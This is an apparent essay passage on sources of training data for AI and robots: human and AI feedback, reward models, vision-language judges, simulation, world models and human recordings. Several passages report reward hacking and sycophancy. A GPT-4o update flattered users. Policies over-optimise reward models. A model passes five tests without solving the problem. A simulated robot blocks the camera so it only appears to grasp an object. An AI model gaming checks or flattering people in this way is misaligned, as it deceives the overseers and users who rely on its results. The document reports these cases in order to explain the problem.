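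But users click when they feel like it, and they reward answers they enjoy, correct or not. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed. A paid annotator can check facts, follow written criteria and judge cases that few users would raise. Developers often combine user data with paid annotation. In the copywriter's second project at Mercor, for example, the developer paid for the grading of real conversations that users had provided free, many of them people who seemed to be practising their English.

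Robots have far fewer users, and a user who dislikes how a robot folded a shirt may just refold it. To learn from this, the robot would have to notice and work out what it had done wrong.

### When the policy exploits the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have compared. Training a policy to earn higher scores can lead to real improvements, but it can also lead to behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

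Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Testing with people would have been expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took their place, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the small model kept rising. Its gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. In the simplest version, where a language model writes many answers and the small reward model picks one, the gold score followed

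gold score ≈ *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers differ from typical ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, and all the improvement is gone when *d* reaches 5. Better reward models allowed more optimisation before the peak, but a developer without a gold model can't tell from the scores where the peak is.

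Fresh comparisons reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds in which the reward model learned from the latest policy's behaviour. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, though it limited how much the policy could improve. A reward model therefore reduces the number of judgements a developer needs, but the developer has to keep buying new ones as the policy changes.

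### Choosing what to ask

A developer can also try to ask people only for comparisons that the reward model can't already predict. If the model assigns a 99 per cent probability to a person picking one clip, the answer carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when the model assigns each clip a 50 per cent probability. In principle, careful selection could make each comparison more than ten times as informative.

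Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They used disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, as *Fleet-DAgger* later did for robots that might need help. Christiano's group called the method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Uncertain pairs can include clips that are hard to tell apart, and people's answers to those are close to random. A set made up of unusual pairs can also neglect ordinary behaviour. It would be better to choose pairs by how much an answer would improve the policy, but that is much harder to calculate.

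### AI feedback and automatic checks

Another model can also make the comparisons. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in which a language model judged answers against written principles. This feedback is fast and cheap, and a developer can get more of it by running more copies of the judge.

But the judge's mistakes can pass into the model it trains. Using several judges removes only the mistakes they don't share. Paying people doesn't guarantee human feedback either. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI.

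Work in code and mathematics can avoid this problem because a computer can check the results. It can run a program to see whether it works, compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or verify each step of a formal proof. A model can then practise by trial and error without a person or AI judge. But these checks can be incomplete. If a program has to pass five tests, a model may learn to return the five expected answers without solving the general problem.

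People also have to build the tests, which means making a specialised practice environment for each task, such as an imitation banking site (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). By February 2026, more than half the training work at the data company Scale AI involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier, according to its head of product for this work. The product head also acknowledged fundamental limits on how well the learned skills carry over to new situations.

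Most professional work has no test as clear as whether a program runs. Developers have therefore paid experts billions of dollars to write marking criteria, according to 凤凰网. The copywriter and her colleagues wrote questions, ideal answers and long lists of what made the answers good. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Even so, if a set of criteria costs $315 and a model applies it to 10,000 attempts, the human part costs about three cents per attempt. The model can still misread an answer, so this method stretches human effort further but reintroduces the errors of AI judges.

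### Can a model tell whether a robot succeeded?

A robot's sensors can sometimes check the result automatically, as they did for Google's grasping arms. But no standard sensor can detect whether a shirt is neatly folded or a cable is fully plugged in. For such tasks, developers increasingly show a recording to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and ask it whether the robot succeeded.

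*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, which corresponds to roughly one error in four.

The models did well when an object had clearly moved to the right or wrong place, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. No judge scored above 0.60 on precise assembly. The deciding detail may occupy a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole table, and the models tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't eliminate this bias. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best judge's score by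 only 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but reversing 160 that had been right. Force or sound recordings might help more, since they register contact directly, but none of the judges used them.

Training a judge specially for robots does not reliably help. *RoboReward* (2026) compared models that scored attempts from 1 to 5. On the paper's own test, a small specialised model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, against 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.85 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Across the sources in *FailBench*, however, the specialised model's balanced accuracy was only 0.62. General models also make serious mistakes. In one example from *RoboReward*, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to an attempt in which the robot missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer shut, but 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot opened it.

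*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) shows how much familiarity matters. Josef Chen, an independent researcher, trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts, about a fifth of them labelled by AI models. He kept an AI label only when two OpenAI models confidently agreed on it and no label from a Claude model contradicted it. The judge looks at ten frames from the main camera and the final frame from any others, then gives a probability that the attempt succeeded.

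| Test recordings | Attempts | Chen's judge | Same model before robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low-cost arm that also appeared in training | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| Laboratories and robots not in the robot training | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% |

The percentages are balanced accuracy. Robot training clearly helped on the familiar arm and made no reliable difference elsewhere. The unfamiliar recordings were probably harder, since the untrained model also did worse on them. Even a person cannot always tell what happened. Chen had one person label 200 videos from hobbyists and other public contributors, and 65 were too ambiguous to judge.

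Newer general models may already do better than the 0.77 reported in *FailBench*. In Chen's test, GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3 per cent on recordings from ArmnetBench, a public collection that both studies used, with only four frames per attempt and no training on the robot. In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 on a sample of the same collection. The samples and prompts differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Chen had also looked at the test recordings while developing his judge, so that judge's own results may be somewhat too high.

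### What the errors cost on a robot

An AI judge is much cheaper than a human one. Chen's judge takes about a quarter of a second per attempt, and 1,000 verdicts cost $0.19 in computing, excluding video processing. A person who earns $30 an hour and needs a minute per attempt would cost $500 for the same number.

Whether the lower accuracy matters depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. Suppose a policy succeeds in 79 per cent of its attempts, as the phone-packing policy did at first, and a judge correctly identifies 77 per cent of successes and 77 per cent of failures. If the policy learns only from attempts the judge accepts, about 7 per cent of them will be failures, a useful improvement on the 21 per cent without a filter, but 23 per cent of the successes will be discarded. If the judge is right 60 per cent of the time, failures make up 15 per cent of the accepted attempts, and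 40 per cent of the successes are discarded.

The risk is greater when the policy trains directly against the verdicts, because it can learn to look successful without doing the task. OpenAI described an early case in 2017, when it announced the method of learning from comparisons. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the object. A model judge that tends to report success when the view is unclear would be easier to fool than the people who judged that robot.

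Testing policies with an inaccurate judge wastes robot time. With perfect scoring, it takes about 196 trials per policy to distinguish a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 90. With a judge that is right 77 per cent of the time, the measured rates would be about 66 and 72 per cent, and detecting that smaller gap takes about 1,150 trials per policy. For phone packing, testing both policies would then take 157 robot-hours instead of 27. The extra 130 hours would cost about $680 in hardware alone, while a person could score the original 392 trials for about $200. A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time would need only about 290 trials per policy.

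Even perfect automatic scoring would save little labour while people still reset the scene by hand. If scoring takes 5 of the 54 seconds between attempts at packing a phone, automating it raises the number of robots one person can serve only from 4.6 to 4.9.

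## How far simulation can replace robot time

One person can handle fewer than five phone-packing robots when the objects have to be reset by hand. In a simulator, software puts every object back instantly, and an extra robot takes up only some memory on a chip. A physics simulator stores the position, speed and mass of every object in a scene. It uses the forces of gravity, motors and contact to calculate where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later, then repeats the calculation from there. A policy can practise in the scene by receiving simulated sensor readings and returning movements.

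### Thousands of robots on one chip

A graphics processor performs the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers at once, so it can simulate thousands of robots together. Simulated time can also run faster than real time. If the chip takes 2 milliseconds to calculate 20 milliseconds of movement, each simulated robot gathers experience at ten times real speed.

A processor that simulates 4,096 robots at real speed gathers 4,096 days of experience each day, or about 11 years. At ten times real speed, it gathers about 112 years. Even at real speed, it would need less than ten minutes to match the 660 robot-hours that the phone-packing fleet gathered in a working day. At that speed, 244 such processors would reach the million days of experience a day in Steinhardt's forecast. They would cover Goldberg's 100,000 years in about five weeks, if a simulated hour were worth as much as a real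 one. If a processor rents for $1 an hour, a simulated robot-hour at real speed costs about a fortieth of a cent, compared with $5.20 for a real robot's hardware.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy on 4,096 simulated four-legged robots. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough terrain in about 20, and it then worked on a real robot. On rough terrain, each simulated robot practised for about 12 minutes, which adds up to 34 days across all of them. The whole gain in speed came from running the robots in parallel, since each robot's 12 minutes of simulated practice took up to 20 minutes of real time, including the time for learning.

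Handling an object took far more experience. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Running at real speed, 4,096 simulated hands would need more than three years to gather that much. Conventional software worked out which faces to turn, and the trained policy only had to turn them without dropping the cube. The real hand succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts from the hardest starting positions and 60 per cent from easier ones.

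### Coping with wrong physics

A policy usually performs worse on a real robot than in the simulator where it learned, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. Simulated motors may respond too quickly, simulated masses may be slightly wrong, and real camera images contain noise and glare that simulated ones may lack. A policy trained by trial and error can also learn to depend on a flaw in the simulator, much as it can exploit a flaw in a reward model.

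One remedy is to measure the real robot and adjust the simulator until the two match. Another is domain randomisation, in which every simulated robot gets slightly different physics. The software draws friction, masses, motor strength and delays at random from chosen ranges. If ξ stands for one such set of values, training looks for the policy π with the highest

average over ξ of score(π, ξ)

Because the policy doesn't receive the values as input, it has to find movements that work across the whole range or learn to infer the physics from how the robot responds. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world is one more variation. OpenAI's training software began with almost no variation and widened each range automatically as the hand improved.

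Wide ranges can make a task impossible, however. Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram paper cup between two fingers. The cup stays in place only if

2 × μ × *F* ≥ 2.9 newtons

where *F* is the force of each finger, μ is the friction coefficient and 2.9 newtons is the cup's weight. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.25, it takes 5.9. If the cup collapses at 5 newtons, no single grip works for both, and a robot that can't feel the cup slipping will fail some of the time. An engineer can narrow the range, but it may then exclude the real cup. Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Point Bridge*, note that choosing good ranges takes careful tuning and substantial human effort, as does matching a simulator to reality by measurement.

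### Why walking is easier to simulate than handling objects

A walking robot touches the ground at a few hard points, and a drone in flight touches nothing. The walking robot's manufacturer knows the mass and shape of every part. One gait can work across a wide range of friction, and each step can correct small errors in the one before.

Goldberg considers simulation reliable for walking, flying and even backflips, but notoriously unreliable for handling objects. The edges and surfaces in contact change constantly, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic variations in a surface, all of which are hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

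Part of the problem is how simulators calculate contact. Many let solid objects overlap slightly, then push them apart with a force like a spring's. A robot whose foot sinks half a millimetre into the floor still walks normally. But if a peg fits its hole with a twentieth of a millimetre to spare, the same overlap is ten times the clearance, and the simulated peg may slide in at an angle that would jam a real one.

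Cloth is even harder to simulate. A simulator typically represents it as a net of points joined by springs, and the right stiffness differs between fabrics. Lei and colleagues' towel-folding policy needed one to three hours of extra training on a real robot to handle a towel of a different material. If simulated cloth differed from real cloth as much as those two towels differed from each other, a policy trained in the simulator would probably also need hours of real practice.

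### Levine's argument against substitutes

Sergey Levine led Google's 2016 grasping experiment and later co-founded Physical Intelligence. In his essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025), he argued that substitutes for real robot data become less useful as models improve. Engineers make simulated data useful by deciding what it has in common with reality. A capable model can tell simulation from reality, however, and may learn a different behaviour for each. Engineers can hide the differences, for example by removing detail from the images, but this also removes information the model could have used.

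When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that pilots learn in simulators, Levine replied that pilots know they will later fly a real plane, so mastering the simulator is never their goal. A model trained on several kinds of data has no goal beyond its training and learns to do well on each kind.

Levine told Brian Heater in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026) that substitutes for real data help most when added to a model already trained on plenty of it, and that real data is easier to collect than many researchers assume. His company has built its models on real data, so he is not a neutral judge, but others can test his argument. If he is right, simulation should work well as a supplement and poorly on its own, except where engineers can hide the differences between simulation and reality without much drawback.

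Recent results fit the first part of this prediction. NVIDIA trained the model in *GR00T N1* (2025) on a mixture of real robot data, videos of people and synthetic data. The company said it took 11 hours to generate 780,000 synthetic recordings, equivalent to 6,500 hours of demonstrations, and that adding them to the real data improved performance by 40 per cent. The company's 40 per cent figure measures the gain from combining synthetic and real data, not from simulation alone.

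Haldar and colleagues trained policies on simulated data alone, and hid the differences between simulation and reality in the way Levine describes. On a real robot, vision-language models find the objects that matter for a task, such as a bowl and a plate, and the software reduces each to a small set of points in space. The simulator supplies the same kind of points, with random errors of about a centimetre to imitate a real camera, so the policy never sees colours or textures in either setting. Across real tasks, these policies did 39 per cent better than earlier methods when each learned a single task, and 44 per cent better when one policy learned several. Adding a small amount of real data increased the advantage to 61 and 66 per cent. Errors of a centimetre are acceptable when putting a bowl on a plate, but this approach would struggle to insert a tight-fitting peg.

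*VIRAL* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used simulation to train a humanoid to walk, pick things up and put them down using camera images. One policy first learned the task by trial and error, given the exact position of everything in the simulation. A second policy then learned to imitate the first from simulated images with random lighting, materials and camera settings. Without any real training data, the second policy worked on a real robot for up to 54 cycles in a row. Rendering images for many simulated robots takes far more computing than Rudin's walkers needed, and He and colleagues found that training became reliable only with tens of graphics processors. The result counts against the strict version of Levine's argument, because the policy used full images and still worked on a real robot.

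Eric Jang, another roboticist, once thought that home robots would require millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now believes that a model can learn general abilities from other broad data, such as data from other robots or recordings made with hand-held grippers, and then needs only a little real robot data to learn control. These examples capture real contact and friction, so they are better evidence for substitutes in general than for simulators.

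Simulation can already replace much of the robot time needed to learn to move solid objects, where an error of a few millimetres does little harm. For handling cloth or fitting parts tightly together, it mainly provides a better starting point for practice on real robots.

### Simulators learned from video

People write the equations in a physics simulator, while a world model learns from recordings how scenes change. The model learns to predict later camera images from recent ones and the robot's next movements. Developers often start from a model trained on ordinary video. A world model can predict how a towel will crumple without anyone measuring the fabric.

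To test a policy, the developer gives the world model a real starting image. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the video whether the attempt succeeded. The developer can also train the policy on these attempts, either by having it imitate the successful ones or by using the judgments as rewards.

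Because each prediction starts from the previous one, errors build up. Suppose the model predicts one second at a time. Each prediction adds an error of 1 millimetre and enlarges the existing error by 20 per cent, because a misplaced gripper pushes objects to the wrong place. After *n* seconds, the error in millimetres is

(1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

If a simulator's prediction gains 1 millimetre of new error each second, and its existing error grows by 20% each second, the total error is 26 millimetres after 10 seconds and 187 after 20. If existing error didn't grow, the total would be 20 millimetres after 20 seconds. Real errors are less regular, and objects in generated video sometimes change shape or vanish.

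Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a world model, *Ctrl-World*, on about 95,000 robot recordings from 564 scenes, and its predictions stayed consistent for more than 20 seconds. That is long enough to pick up an object and put it down, but less than half the time it takes to fold a towel and about a tenth of the time it takes to pack a phone. They then had one of Physical Intelligence's models practise inside Ctrl-World and retrained it on the successful attempts. The model's average success rate rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent.

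*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, a 2025 study by Quevedo, Liang and Yang, compared predicted success with real success. The world model ranked policies in the right order but got their scores wrong. It underestimated policies when they made familiar movements and overestimated them when they made unusual ones. The overestimates are probably due partly to the training data, since robot recordings mostly show competent behaviour and include few examples of unusual movements failing. A policy trained in such a world model could learn to favour unusual movements.

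Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* checked a world model's predictions of how well robot policies would perform against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The model correctly predicted which policies would do better, even in scenes with new objects or backgrounds.

A correct ranking from simulation is enough to discard the worst of 20 candidate policies without using a robot. Confirming that a policy succeeds 99 per cent of the time rather than 95 requires predictions with an error well below four percentage points, and neither study shows that accuracy. This comparison therefore still takes roughly 560 real trials. World models also need real recordings for training, so they make robot time more productive but don't eliminate the need for it.

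World models may remain weak at predicting physical contact. Levine told Patel that a model trained to predict everything in a video has trouble working out what is relevant. The few pixels that show whether a plug is fully inserted contribute almost nothing to the average prediction error. Generalist (2026), a company that trains robot models, wrote that world models were "having their moment" in early 2026 but warned against treating them as a goal in themselves. It suggested that any method should aim for a success rate above 99 per cent with about one hour of robot data per task.

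### People who steer simulated robots

Recording demonstrations in simulation requires no robot, but many still need a human operator to perform the task. *CyberDemo*, by Wang (2024), argued that human demonstrations recorded in simulation could teach a real task better than demonstrations on the real robot.

In *MATE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two people wearing virtual-reality equipment steer two simulated humanoids in the same scene. In one task, the first humanoid puts down a bottle, and the second picks it up and delivers it. A successful episode took 89 seconds with physical robots and 41 seconds in simulation. The gap is actually larger, because only the simulated time includes resets. Each humanoid still had its own operator, so a simulated episode required 82 seconds of paid work, compared with at least 178 for a physical one.

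Software then multiplied the recordings by moving the objects to new positions, adjusting the robots' movements to match, and keeping the results that passed automatic checks. This turned 903 human episodes into 2,500, or 24.1 hours of data. A policy trained on the bottle task succeeded in nine of ten simulated trials and seven of ten real ones, with a person in the partner's role. With so few trials, the true success rate on the real robot could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The policy had no real training data for this task, but it was based on a pretrained model, so it had also learned from data other than the simulated recordings.

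*Towards Scalable Robot Learning without Physical Robots* (Park, 2025) reports almost the same increase in speed. People who had never steered a robot used an Apple headset to control simulated robots and collected data 2.1 times as fast as with real ones. Much of the gain came from not having to reset the scene or deal with hardware faults.

Operators are easier to find if they don't have to come to a laboratory. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lets people steer a simulated robot in a data centre by moving an ordinary smartphone, which the robot's gripper follows. In five days, more than 50 inexperienced operators in nine countries recorded 6,746 demonstrations. An earlier user study contributed another 764, for a total of 50.6 hours.

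Four operators can share one graphics processor, which cuts the computing cost to $1.92 per 1,000 demonstrations if each operator records 120 an hour. At that pace, 1,000 demonstrations take 8.3 hours of work, which would cost about $23 at the Chinese wage of 20 yuan an hour and $250 at $30 an hour. Labour would make up more than 90 per cent of the total in both cases.

The recordings were good enough to teach easy tasks. In simulation, the best policies picked up an object in every test but completed the longest task, set in a kitchen, in only 12 per cent. For a test on a real arm, Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on 98 new demonstrations recorded on that arm, and it succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts. This shows that people can steer a real robot with a phone, but it doesn't show that the simulated recordings would help train one.

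### Who builds the simulated world

Trial and error in simulation needs no operator, but engineers have to build the scene and set up the training, including the reward, the policy's inputs and outputs, and the starting positions. Park calls this work "environment shaping" and considers it the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on more tasks. Even starting positions can be difficult to set. If software shifts the dishes in a dishwasher at random, most end up overlapping in ways real dishes can't. For a cluttered bin, engineers often drop the objects from a height in random order and let the simulator compute where they land.

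Park measured how much these choices matter by removing one at a time from three standard simulated tasks.

| Removed from the setup | Humanoid's score | Robot hand's score | Four-legged robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
| Reward for partial progress | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
| Selected and scaled sensor inputs | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| Controller between policy and motors | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
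| Ending an attempt early after a failure | 705 | 0 | −43 |
| Varied starting positions | 5,735 | 0 | −17 |

Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column. Most of the changes ruined training for at least one robot, and the damage differed between robots, so an engineer can't simply copy a setup from one task to another. The engineers' choices were not always the best, since the hand scored 141,155 when it trained on a single target position instead of the varied targets they had chosen.

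Language models can do some of this work. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote reward code, received the training results and revised the code. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. When Park applied the same method to other parts of the setup, GPT-4 sometimes failed to produce working code. Current models are much better programmers, so those failures are weak evidence about what is possible in 2026. A more lasting difficulty is that the settings interact. Changing either of two settings alone can make the results worse, even when changing both would improve them. Finding good combinations therefore takes many training runs, though low-cost simulation makes this more practical.

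Simulated scenes are also becoming easier to build. Haldar and colleagues point to generative tools that create objects and whole rooms automatically. For tasks that involve handling objects, however, a generated drawer needs realistic weight and friction as well as a realistic appearance, and someone may have to check these against a real drawer.

Agarwal and colleagues expect the supply of varied, high-quality scenes to become the next bottleneck as demonstrations get easier to collect. Their operators worked on only six tasks, and the researchers had built four of them from scratch. Another 50 operators would have recorded more demonstrations of the same six tasks. Ai and colleagues' experiments suggest, however, that a robot learns to handle new tasks mainly from variety.

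## How far recordings of people can replace robot time

Homes, shops and factories already contain the variety that engineers have to build into a simulator. People handle objects there all day, and developers can record them with handheld grippers, sensor gloves or cameras. These recordings need no robot and involve real friction and contact. But a person's hand differs from a robot's, so software has to convert the person's movements into ones the robot can make. The recordings also miss some of what the person feels.

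### From handheld grippers to internet video

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, orders the recording methods by how far their data is from movements a robot can execute. Handheld grippers, in which a person does the task with a pair of robot-like fingers, come closest. In one design, the Universal Manipulation Interface, a camera on the gripper films the objects, and software combines the images with motion-sensor readings to work out the gripper's path. The recording also shows how far the fingers are open. When a robot with the same fingers and camera does the task, its camera captures almost the same picture.

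Software converts such a recording into robot motion by calculating the joint angles that would make the robot follow the gripper's path. It has to leave out paths the arm cannot follow and allow for the robot's delay. The recording contains no data about the robot's joints or motors, and usually none about force. A newer handheld design, FreeTacMan, has touch sensors that record contact along with the video.

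Sensor gloves capture all five fingers. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, used gloves that record the position and orientation of 25 points in each hand, with a separate tracker on each wrist. The robot's hand has 22 joints. For each instant, software searches for the joint angles that best match the person's fingers within each joint's limits, a step called retargeting. The match is never exact because the two hands differ in shape, and where the person gripped an object firmly, a gap of a millimetre between the robot's thumb and finger can leave it with no grip. The gloves also don't measure how hard the fingers press.

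A head-mounted camera is cheaper and leaves the hands free, but software then has to estimate the movements from images. It first works out how the camera moved through the room, then locates points on each hand relative to the camera. Together these give the position and orientation of the wrist, *W*, at every moment. The policy learns the relative movement

Δ*W* = *W*₀⁻¹ *W*ₜ

which describes the wrist at time *t* as seen from where it started. If the wrist moves 10 centimetres forward and turns 15 degrees, the robot's gripper should do the same, wherever the person stood.

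Fingers are harder to follow because they often disappear behind the object. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) let their model learn when to grip from robot recordings alone, rather than trying to estimate how far a human hand had opened. That works for a simple gripper, but when Zheng and colleagues left finger movements out of the training data for their 22-joint hand, the hand often held tools too weakly or closed too early.

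Internet video is the most plentiful source and the furthest from a robot's movements. It often shows people from across the room, through an unknown camera, with cuts between steps. A single camera also leaves the scale uncertain, since a 10-centimetre mug half a metre away looks the same size as a 20-centimetre mug a metre away. Software that mistakes the first for the second will also double its estimate of how far the person's hand moved. *Physical AI* therefore treats such video mainly as a way to learn what objects look like and the order in which people do things.

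### Generalist's recordings

Generalist has built its models on a large collection of wearable recordings. The company itself reported all the figures for its models. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that in November 2025 the company had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It also reports that errors fell predictably as the dataset grew. When Generalist announced its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, it had over 500,000 hours, or 57 years. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in 2025 contained about one year of data.

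Generalist described the sources of its data differently in its two announcements. In the first, it credited "1,000s of data collection devices and robots". In the second, it said that it pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 only on recordings from low-cost devices that people wear, with no robot data. Both statements can be true if the robots supplied data only for later training on particular tasks, but the company doesn't explain the difference. If robots did contribute to pretraining, Generalist's results are weaker evidence that recordings of people can replace robot time.

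After pretraining, GEN-1 learned each task from about one hour of robot data. Generalist reports its success rates on three tasks and compares them with those of GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
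| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19 to 64 per cent is the better evidence for the recordings, because it compares the same model with and without them. The further rise to 99 per cent came from more recordings along with better algorithms, practice by trial and error, and other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the extra recordings contributed. Generalist also chose these tasks, and acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99 per cent. It reports that GEN-1 packed phones more than 100 times in a row without help, but a run of 100 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. This result isn't comparable with the 96-robot fleet's, because the task takes GEN-1 about 15 seconds and the fleet's version takes more than three minutes.

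In August 2026 Generalist removed the training step for some tasks. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that receives one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input and then attempts the task. A person can record the demonstration with handheld grippers, and in some cases the robot can watch a person's bare hands. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average. After ten training updates on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), it reached 83 per cent.

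Harvey (2026), in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, notes that the single demonstration leaves the model's parameters unchanged. So the robot loses the skill once the example leaves its 30-second memory, and someone has to supply the example again. This is easy if the example is on file. The success rate is a bigger problem, because a robot that fails four times in ten still needs a person nearby, and raising the rate from 83 to 99 per cent may take much more than five minutes of data.

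### Whether collection limits training

Generalist said in 2025 that its computers could absorb 6.85 years of recordings, or about 60,000 hours, in a day of training. Its collectors were adding 10,000 hours a week, which the computers could process in four hours at that rate. These figures suggest but don't prove that collection holds the company back and computing doesn't.

This inference is weak because a model can learn from the same recording many times. At that speed, one pass over 270,000 hours of recordings takes four and a half days, and ten passes take 45. GEN-1.5 trained for more than eight months, and its error on recordings it had not seen was still falling. If its computers worked at the same speed as GEN-0's, they processed over 14 million hours, or nearly 30 passes over half a million hours. But Generalist was also adding data and changing the model, so the improvement did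 not come from repetition alone. The figure of 6.85 years also depends on how many computers Generalist chose to use.

Repeating the same data eventually stops helping. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) reports results from training a model for 100,000 updates on small parts of a dataset. With 5 per cent of the data, the model's error on unseen recordings was lowest after 6,000 updates and had risen by 24.7 per cent by the end. With 10 per cent, it was lowest after 12,000 updates. Doubling the data doubled the number of useful updates, so the number of useful passes through the data stayed about the same. If this pattern holds for larger datasets, data collection limits training only after the model has made all the passes that help. Generalist's announcements don't include that number.

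### How much robot data a human recording replaces

*DUET* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares how long it takes to collect robot and human demonstrations of tasks for two cooperating robots, such as tilting a board until the fruit on it slides into a basket. Two people either steered the robots (teleoperation) or did the task themselves in front of cameras. Averaged over four tasks, each successful episode took 228 seconds to collect by teleoperation and 42 seconds by human demonstration, which was 5.4 times as fast.

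A policy trained on 60 human and 30 robot episodes per task did better on all four tasks than one trained on 50 robot episodes per task. On average, then, three human episodes were more than enough to replace one robot episode. Total collection time for the four tasks fell by only 18 per cent, from 761 minutes to 625, because the remaining robot episodes still took 457 minutes. Robot time fell by 40 per cent.

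These policies were unreliable. The one trained on 50 robot episodes succeeded in only a third to a half of its tests, and human recordings may be less useful for removing the last few failures. The comparison probably understates how fast human demonstration is, because Zhao and colleagues used their most experienced teleoperator, sometimes with an assistant for resets, while the people doing the tasks by hand had no outside help.

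Kareer and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, found that recordings of people could replace robot data at a better rate for some tasks. They collected 14 hours of head-camera recordings to teach a large pretrained model things that its robot data did not cover. For example, the model had learned to put eggs into cartons but not to sort them by colour. Five hours of recordings of people sorting eggs raised its sorting accuracy from 57 to 78 per cent. For this task and for tidying a dresser, human recordings were nearly as good as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. For clearing a table, they were much worse: the model scored 25 per cent with human recordings and 65 per cent with the robot's own data. Data from a different type of robot also fell short on that task, so the gap probably reflects the difficulty of learning from any body unlike the robot's own.

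The good results depended on robot data that the company had already paid for. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on different shares of that data. Adding human recordings did not help models pretrained on no robot data or on only a quarter of its variety, but it produced large gains in models pretrained on three quarters or more. Models with little robot pretraining represented human and robot scenes completely separately. These representations began to overlap as the variety of robot data grew, which probably let the models apply what they learned from one to the other.

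Zheng and colleagues started with human data instead. They pretrained a model on up to 20,000 hours of head-camera video, then trained it on at most 100 robot demonstrations per task. As the video increased from 1,000 hours to 20,000, the average score for completing five difficult tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with credit for partial progress. The model's error in predicting human movements followed a simple formula:

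error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

The paper defines *D* as the number of hours, but the error can't be negative, as it would then be above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the measured range, or by about 0.002 with each doubling. At that rate it would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the gains must shrink before then. *Motus2* (2026) reports the same kind of trend between 2,000 and 20,000 hours for cameras with two lenses.

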